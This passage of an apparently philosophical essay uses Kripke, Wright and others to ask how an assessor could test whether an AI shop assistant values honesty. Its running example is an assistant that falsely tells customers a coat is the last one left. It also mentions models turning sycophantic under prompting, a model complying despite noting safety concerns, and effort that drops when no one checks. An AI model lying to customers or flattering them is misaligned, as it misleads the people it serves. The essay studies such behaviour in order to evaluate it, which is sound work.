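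They also note that if people consistently gave low ratings to ethical answers, the model would probably start to give unethical ones. This is a problem for their view, because if the ratings determine what is correct, those raters haven't taught the model anything wrong. Kripke's community raises the same problem, since it couldn't be mistaken as long as it agreed. In the shop's case, raters who liked a sense of urgency could have made "the last one left" a correct answer.

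Anagnou and Salge agree that fine-tuning is social maintenance. Someone who trains a dog with treats uses something the dog already wants, but in fine-tuning, they argue, the developer designs the reward and so also supplies the model's stake in it. Afterwards the model acts as though pleasing the user mattered to it. Once people are using the model, the reward is gone, leaving an emulated regularity that others maintained in training but nobody has maintained in its new setting. It can become a norm again only if the model's behaviour responds to how the people or systems around it react.

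The contrast with the dog gives less support than it seems to for Anagnou and Salge's claim that a fine-tuned habit is merely emulated. The experimenters also supplied the stake in the naming game, and Anagnou and Salge still count the shared name as a norm. They say that what matters in their framework is whether others can affect a stake, not where it came from. Their claim must therefore rest on the change of community between training and use.

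That makes the answer depend on who belongs to the community. A woman who moves abroad might keep her childhood table manners in a country where nobody notices them. Her new neighbours have never maintained those manners, so the second test seems to class them as emulated. Yet her parents corrected her in person, and most people would say she had internalised a norm. A fine-tuned model resembles her in one respect, because people judged its own answers and their judgements changed it. A model that conforms because of text it has read is more like someone who learned table manners from novels. Anagnou and Salge use the same term for both. If raters and developers count as part of a fine-tuned model's community, the honesty it acquired through fine-tuning could pass the second test as an internalised norm.

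*Asymmetric Communication* objects that fine-tuning never gives a model the raters' reasons. It argues that people's assessments become a training signal, and that the model can't take in why people preferred some answers because "there is nowhere inside the system for reasons to reside". A rating does come without a reason. But the paper also holds that meaning and understanding depend on taking part in a practice and aren't inner possessions, even in people. On that view, reasons don't reside inside people either, so the lack of reasons inside a model can't be what distinguishes it from people.

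People also learn their first rules without reasons. In the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars's account, as Janović and Babič (2026) describe it in *Use Theory of Meaning and Generative AI*, speakers who already know the rules of a language reinforce some of a learner's responses and not others until the learner's speech fits the pattern. Only later can the learner state the rules and use them to criticise what people say. If Sellars is right, a habit produced by conditioning can become a norm the learner holds.

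Janović and Babič doubt that chatbots pass this test. They think a learning algorithm that people created and run takes the place of the community, and that a chatbot revises an answer only when someone prompts it to. The claim about revision is too strong for current systems, because the reasoning models in Tsui's tests often revisited an error without being asked. How far the algorithm replaces the community depends on the training, since a model that learned from people's ratings has had at least some exposure to their judgement.

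Sellars's learner eventually applies the rules to other people, and an assessor can check whether the assistant does the same. She sets up a conversation in which another assistant has already told a customer that a coat is the last one left, and she gives the assistant being tested a stock list that shows twelve. The customer asks only about delivery. If the assistant corrects the claim anyway, it is holding the other assistant to the standard without waiting for a complaint. If it answers the question and lets the claim stand, it may have learned only how to deal with customers who object.

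## Step 7. Ask whether passing these tests amounts to valuing

Suppose the shop assistant passes every test so far. It flags its lies but few of its true answers, takes a lie back before the customer pays, removes the false label when someone shows it the stock list, and stands by a true answer when the manager complains. One could still doubt that it values honesty, because the tests may not measure what they seem to, or because valuing may not be the same thing as what they measure.

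### Standards of correction with odd exceptions

The assistant has objected to only finitely many lies, so Kripke's argument applies to its objections as well as to its answers. Its standard might be honesty, or it might be a counterpart of quonesty, under which a false statement is a mistake on orders up to £500 and a lost sale is a mistake on larger orders. Both standards fit every flag, retraction and concession the assessor has collected, and testing larger orders would only raise the £500 limit. If she asks the assistant to review its own objections, its reviews will also be finite in number and fit more than one standard.

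McDowell and Barry Stroud think the sceptic is asking for something nobody should try to supply. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Stroud describes the paradox as "an expression of an unsatisfiable demand". The sceptic wants facts that someone could recognise without already understanding a language, and rules for what it would be correct to say given those facts. But a person would have to understand the rules before she could use them, so they couldn't be how she first came to understand a language.

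This is a form of non-reductionism, the view that we can't explain facts about meaning and rule-following without appealing to meaning and rules. Kripke considered a version on which meaning addition is a primitive state of its own kind. He called it desperate because it leaves the state mysterious, and he didn't see how any finite state could rule out a quus-like interpretation. Boghossian replies that Kripke needed to show that such states are inherently strange, and didn't. The encyclopedia raises a different objection, that we can give up Stroud's "unsatisfiable demand" and still ask what makes standards of correctness possible.

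If non-reductionists are right, the assessor's failure to find a more basic fact that makes honesty the assistant's standard leaves open whether the assistant has that standard. In Miller's version, a man means addition because he intends to use the plus sign as addition requires, and it is a primitive fact that his intention concerns addition and not quaddition. Miller thinks this is partly because the man is human, since human nature all but guarantees that ordinary training succeeds. Nothing guarantees this for a language model, so the assessor can take less for granted about the assistant than a teacher can about a pupil. GPT-4o, for instance, generalized from 6,000 insecure answers about code in a way its trainers didn't expect.

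Ginsborg explains more than Stroud does, but she also takes something as basic, which is the attitude that an answer is appropriate. The child in her example, who counts by twos, takes 42 to be right without knowing the rule. *Primitive Normativity* builds an account of meaning on this attitude. A woman means addition by "plus" if she is disposed to answer with the sum and, as she does so, takes each answer to be appropriate given her earlier ones. If she forgets to carry and says 115 instead of 125, she has made a mistake because 115 isn't the answer she was disposed to regard as appropriate.

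A sceptic could say that by "appropriate" the woman meant "quappropriate", so 5 was the fitting answer all along. Ginsborg replies that the woman never gave herself the rule "go on appropriately", so it doesn't matter what she used to mean by the word. Ginsborg thinks this is an advantage over Lewis's suggestion that adding is going on in the same way as before. Someone who relies on that suggestion has to follow a rule such as "do the same", and the sceptic can reinterpret "same".

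Ginsborg admits that she assumes one normative attitude without explaining it. One objection in the encyclopedia is that a pattern of responses someone finds appropriate can still fit several meanings, and that it would be hard to choose between them by appealing to dispositions. Her treatment of disagreement also creates a problem for an assessor. If one child is sure that 42 comes after 40 and another is just as sure that 43 does, Ginsborg sides with the first because 42 strikes us as right, and she denies that the two claims are on a par. This is reasonable among people who share that reaction, but an assessor is partly trying to find out whether a model shares the assessor's reactions.

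Because of the regress, no set of tests could single out the assistant's standard by elimination. The same is true of an honest shopkeeper's standard, so this isn't a reason to think less of the assistant. In practice, the assessor should vary the situations in which she invites corrections as widely as those in which she tests conduct.

### Apologies learned from text

People write a great deal about their mistakes, so a model trained to predict their text will learn to write like someone who regrets a lie. In a story that Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued before fine-tuning, Linda wants her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he wants it himself, and David writes her a lukewarm reference. Anthropic argues that the model had to represent what both characters believed, intended and wanted to write this. Such a model could presumably also write a remorseful David without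 having any remorse itself.

We can't infer that a model can only imitate from the fact that it was trained to predict text. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, call this kind of inference the redescription fallacy. It overlooks later training, which gives models aims other than predicting text, and it mistakes the objective that shaped a system for a full description of what the system does. They add that good performance is only defeasible evidence of competence, because a system can succeed by relying on superficial cues.

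Some results couldn't be evidence against imitation. An assistant that apologises when a customer catches it in a lie, or explains eloquently why lying is wrong, is doing what people do in much of its training text. Other results could be, and Millière and Buckner describe grammar research that the assessor could copy.

Linguists often test models with pairs of sentences that differ in a single feature. The assessor can similarly change only the number of coats on the stock list, from twelve to one, which makes the claim "the last one left" true. If the assistant still takes the claim back, it is probably reacting to a phrase that is often a lie. If it lets the claim stand, its retractions depend on the facts.

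A developer can also control the training text. Researchers trained models only on sentences in which the subject stood next to the verb, and the models still chose the right verb form when many words separated the subject from the verb. A developer could remove every retraction of a sales claim from a small model's training text and test whether the model still learned to retract such claims. If it did, that would count against copying, although the model might have learned from other kinds of retractions.

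Changing a model's internal states gives a more direct test. When researchers erased the information about whether a noun was singular or plural, the model got worse at making verbs agree. An engineer could try erasing the information that a claim conflicts with the stock list. If the assistant then stopped retracting lies but still apologised for late parcels, its retractions would depend on detecting the conflict. Finding the right information to erase is hard. Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal states, to recognise true statements. On the negations of the same statements, the probes did worse than chance, so they had probably learned to detect something that merely tended to accompany truth.

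These results would be evidence against shallow imitation, in which the model repeats the words people use in such situations. But a perfect imitator of an honest person would pass every behavioural test that the honest person passes, so the results can't rule out deeper imitation, in which the model works out what an honest assistant would do and then does it.

The assessor can still find out how much the imitation depends on the role the model has been given. If the assistant keeps retracting lies when the prompt casts it as a ruthless salesman, it isn't just playing the role in the prompt. But fine-tuning may have given it an honest role that it plays almost everywhere. We can compare an actor's honest character with how he behaves outside the theatre, but a model that plays the honest assistant in every conversation has no behaviour outside the role to compare. On the surface-account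 of valuing, it may not matter that the honesty began as a role, but on the layer-account, it matters whether the model has a state that represents honesty as valuable or only one that represents how a character would behave.

### Whether people meet the standard

In *Rule-Following Without Reasons*, Wright (2007) argues that nothing guides the most basic human rule-following. If he is right, we can't conclude that a model is unable to follow a rule just because nothing guides it and it only responds as training has disposed it to.

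Wright begins with castling in chess. A player may castle if neither the king nor the rook has moved and certain other conditions hold. She can check that these conditions hold and conclude that she may castle. He calls this the modus ponens model, after the inference from "if P, then Q" and "P" to "Q". It works for castling because someone can see whether a piece has moved without knowing anything about castling.

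The model fails for the word "red". The rule would have to be that if a thing is such-and-such, it is correct to call it red, and the only way to fill in "such-and-such" seems to be with "red". A person would already need the concept to apply the rule for it. Wright concludes that in basic cases, such as naming colours or continuing simple series, people "are not really guided by" anything. They follow the rule blindly, as Wittgenstein put it. A person's knowledge of such a rule is her competence with the word, not something she consults. Wright thinks all rule-following involves these basic cases.

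Boghossian's *Blind Rule-Following* (2012) reaches a similar conclusion by asking what it is to accept a rule. Suppose a scientist has programmed a man's brain to make him answer every email as soon as it arrives. He conforms to the rule of answering immediately but doesn't follow it. To follow it, he has to accept it, and his acceptance has to explain his replies and be his reason for them. A calculator meets only part of this condition, because its programming explains its answers but it doesn't act for reasons.

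Boghossian then finds a problem with each of the obvious accounts of accepting a rule. If accepting a rule is having an intention, the man has to infer from it what to do, which starts the regress described in the introduction. If accepting a rule is just being disposed to conform to it, the acceptance can't explain the disposition, because nothing explains itself. Yet we can't give up the idea of rule-following, since deductive reasoning, including Boghossian's own argument, depends on it. He calls this an antinomy. The only way out he can see, short of scepticism, is to treat applying a rule as something primitive that involves no inference, and he isn't sure this makes sense.

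In *Comments on Boghossian*, Broome (2012) accepts that some rule-following can't involve reasoning if rule-following is to explain what reasoning is. Miller is less troubled by the regress. He thinks someone trained in a practice can apply its rules directly, without any further inference or rule.

The complaint that nothing guides the model is therefore too strong, since it would also disqualify a woman who calls a tomato red. The model may still differ from her, because Wright thinks that even her blind judgements are rational in a limited sense. They involve intentionality (roughly, being about something) and a willingness to accept correction. Whether a model's states have intentionality is in dispute, but Steps 5 and 6 test its willingness to accept correction, so Wright's view fits the proposal fairly well.

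Honesty also isn't a basic case, because "Do not assert what you take to be false" is more like the rule for castling. A shop worker doesn't need any idea of honesty to see that the list shows twelve coats. She can then apply the rule and conclude that she mustn't call this one the last. Honest people sometimes reason this way and act on it, so it is fair to ask whether the assistant does too. People often manage to act on such reasoning, but DeepSeek R1 noted safety concerns in its reasoning and complied anyway.

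### The referee who doesn't care about handball

A football referee treats a handball as a breach of the rules. He penalises it, reverses his own decision when the video shows he was wrong, and explains himself to the players. He might still think the handball rule is silly and be glad if it were abolished. He would pass versions of all three tests without valuing the rule.

In "Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives" (1972), Philippa Foot made the related point that a rule of etiquette can apply to someone without automatically giving him a reason to follow it. The rule that people should answer a third-person invitation in the third person applies even to someone who thinks it is nonsense and has no wish to comply. Whether he has a reason to comply depends on his interests and desires. Foot held, more controversially, that morality is no different in this respect. A man could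 therefore know the rules of etiquette thoroughly, wince at his own slips and apologise for them, only because he dreads embarrassment.

The referee does care about something, such as fair play or his fee, and he enforces the handball rule because of it. But this helps the assessor only if she can find out what the assistant's corrections depend on, and she has learned little about that from the tests so far. The assistant loses nothing by flagging a lie, and although it may lose a sale by retracting one, she doesn't know whether sales matter to it.

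*Do LLMs Have Desires?* suggests looking at effort, arguing that people show that they value something by acting to achieve it, and that they value one thing more than another by putting more effort into it. In experiments where a model chooses between two described options, it can do neither, so even very consistent choices don't show that anything motivates it.

The assessor could have a customer ask whether a coat is waterproof when the product description doesn't mention it. The assistant can guess or search the supplier's files, where finding the answer takes about ten searches. On other occasions, finding a discount that might close the sale takes the same number of searches. If the assistant averaged eight searches for the true answer and two for the discount, that would be some evidence that the truth matters more to it, provided it is equally able to find both.

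A referee may also work hard because he is well paid, so the assessor should check whether the effort continues without the pay. A referee who values fair play will probably admit to a handball when he plays a casual game in the park. The assistant always works from some prompt, but the assessor can remove the instructions about accuracy and give it a task whose results nobody seems likely to check.

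The effort test doesn't cover everything people normally mean by valuing. Jahn and Beck's example of a romantic partnership included emotional responses to how the partnership is going, and none of these tests measures emotion. On the surface-account, an assistant without emotions might still have enough of the characteristic dispositions to count as valuing honesty. On the layer-account, even all of those dispositions together would only be evidence that it values honesty. Foot's point therefore succeeds against the claim that flagging, self-correction and answerability are enough for valuing. Those three behaviours are better evidence that the assistant follows a rule of honesty than that it cares about honesty.

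### Caring without a standard

The tests might also be too strict. Agnieszka Jaworska argued in 2007 that young children can care about things before they can reflect on their own motives. She says caring consists of emotions and desires that stay consistent with one another over time and centre on one object. A small boy who cares about his sister is upset when she is hurt, wants to comfort her and is happy when she gets better. Many people would say something similar about a dog and its owner. If neither the boy nor the dog needs the idea of a mistake to care, a model might care about something and still fail every test.

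A defender of the tests could reply that young children already have some idea of correctness. *Naïve normativity* develops Ginsborg's idea and suggests that social minds in general may be able to reason about how others should act, even without language or the ability to think about their own thinking. A toddler who protests when her father skips a page of a bedtime story might sense that he has read it wrong, although she couldn't state a rule. But she might just be disappointed, and it is hard to tell which.

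The reply is more convincing when the thing someone cares about is itself a standard of conduct, such as honesty. The boy's sister isn't one, so he can care about her without judging his own conduct. But to care about honesty, and not just about the people one might deceive, a person has to distinguish honest statements from dishonest ones and care whether her own are honest. So an assistant that failed every test could hardly value honesty, but it might still care about its customers.

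It would be difficult to find out whether the assistant cared. People can tell that a child cares from his face, his tears and the way he keeps coming back to his sister. The assistant can write that it is upset, but it could have learned to write this from text, so this too may be imitation.

### The values that best explain the behaviour

An interpretationist would say that the assessor needs only the assistant's behaviour and the best explanation of it. On this view, associated with Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, someone has certain beliefs and desires if her behaviour makes sense as that of a rational agent who has them. By extension, a model holds the values that best explain what it does.

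In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) apply interpretationism to language models. They consider models that seem to introduce new names, such as a name for part of a picture the model has drawn with keyboard characters. Naming something new seems to require an intention to refer to it, and a model can't simply have inherited that intention from its training text. According to interpretationism, the model can have this intention if that best explains its behaviour, whatever its internal workings and whether or not it is conscious.

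Interpretationism is close to dispositionalism. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) points out that both rely on how an agent is disposed to act, but that interpretationism puts more emphasis on making sense of the agent's behavior as a whole. The paper discusses a software agent whose many conversations over a day gradually lead to a party. Without the goal of holding the party, little would connect the conversations or explain why the party happened.

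An interpretationist who had only the record to go on should doubt that the shop assistant values honesty, since the refund rule fits the record better. But an assistant that cared only about earning the most after refunds wouldn't take back a lie just before the customer paid. An interpretationist therefore treats the test results as further behaviour to explain, which can change which explanation is best, and doesn't treat passing the tests as a condition of valuing.

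A difficulty for this view is that the best explanation may change with the prompt. Cook, Modig and colleagues (2025) studied games in which one player divides money with another. Most models favoured equal splits, but reframing the game in the prompt reliably shifted their preferences. The Kempner Institute's *Using Cognitive Models to Reveal Value Trade-offs in Language Models* reports that models usually put being informative before being kind, but that a prompt can easily make them sycophantic. An interpretationist could say that such a model has different values in different situations, or that it has one more general value, such as being whatever the prompt seems to call for. In the second case, the model would be honest only when the prompt seemed to call for honesty.

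Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) examine language models' internal representations and dispositions to act in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* They argue that the representations satisfy key conditions from several philosophical theories. But Millière and Buckner explain that variation in a model's outputs across prompts casts doubt on whether it has stable beliefs. The same variation would cast doubt on whether it has stable values.

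Some philosophers reject this approach. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that a model's outputs have literal meaning only if certain intentions lie behind them, and that models can't plausibly have those intentions. If they are right, the assistant has never asserted anything, so it has never lied or told the truth. A fictionalist would deny that the assistant really has values but allow the shop to talk as if it did, because doing so is useful.

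### Four assistants with the same record

Imagine four assistants that each told the truth in 990 conversations and lied in the same ten. All four lie about clearance stock whenever the assessor replays those conversations, and they answer customers' other questions alike. They differ only in the later tests:

| Test | Seller | Pleaser | Confessor | Corrector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 4: lies flagged, of 10 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
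| Step 4: true answers flagged, of 100 | 2 | 60 | 3 | 3 |
| Step 5: lies retracted before the customer pays, of 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Step 6: false labels removed after a customer cites the stock list, of 10 | 0 | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| Step 6: true answers kept when the manager complains, of 10 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 10 |

The pleaser retracts nothing before the customer pays, because nobody has complained yet. The confessor identifies its lies when the assessor asks it to review them, but rarely does anything about them.

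Here a dispositionalist goes by how an assistant answers customers, and a communitarian, like Kripke, goes by whether other people can count on it. A defender of normative attitudes asks what it treats as a mistake. Their verdicts would be roughly these:

| View | Seller | Pleaser | Confessor | Corrector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dispositionalist | Follows "be honest except about clearance stock" | The same | The same | The same |
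| Communitarian | Not honest about clearance stock | Not honest, because any complaint changes its answers | Not honest about clearance stock | Honest, if people accept its lies as slips that it repairs |
| Defender of normative attitudes | Doesn't treat lies as mistakes | Has no standard of honesty, only a habit of giving way | Knows the standard but rarely holds itself to it | Follows honesty, and values it if it also cares |
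| Interpretationist | Values profit | Values approval | Values sales, and perhaps honesty when someone raises the subject | Values honesty, with a bad habit about clearance stock |

The dispositionalist can't distinguish the four because the error problem makes the ten lies part of the rule. If he follows Jackman and counts all of an assistant's dispositions together, including its dispositions to flag and retract what it has said, his verdicts will be much closer to the interpretationist's. The communitarian's verdicts depend on who counts as part of the practice. *Asymmetric Communication* would deny that any of the four follows a rule of honesty, since it holds that no model has the necessary place in a practice.

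The confessor is the hardest to classify. A smoker may sincerely believe she should quit but light another cigarette anyway, and few people would conclude that she doesn't value her health. The confessor might value honesty but be weak-willed. However, a weak-willed person usually does what she thinks is right when it is easy, as when the smoker turns down a cigarette she doesn't want. Removing a label takes the confessor a moment, yet it did so in only two of the ten conversations where it could have. Weakness is therefore a poor explanation, unless the label brings in sales that the confessor finds hard to give up.

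The corrector does best on three of the four views, but it could still be like the referee. To check, the assessor should give it the waterproof coat task, where the details take ten searches to find, once with a prompt that asks for accuracy and once with a prompt that doesn't mention it. If it searches the files only when asked for accuracy and otherwise guesses, it is probably following the shop's standard rather than one of its own.
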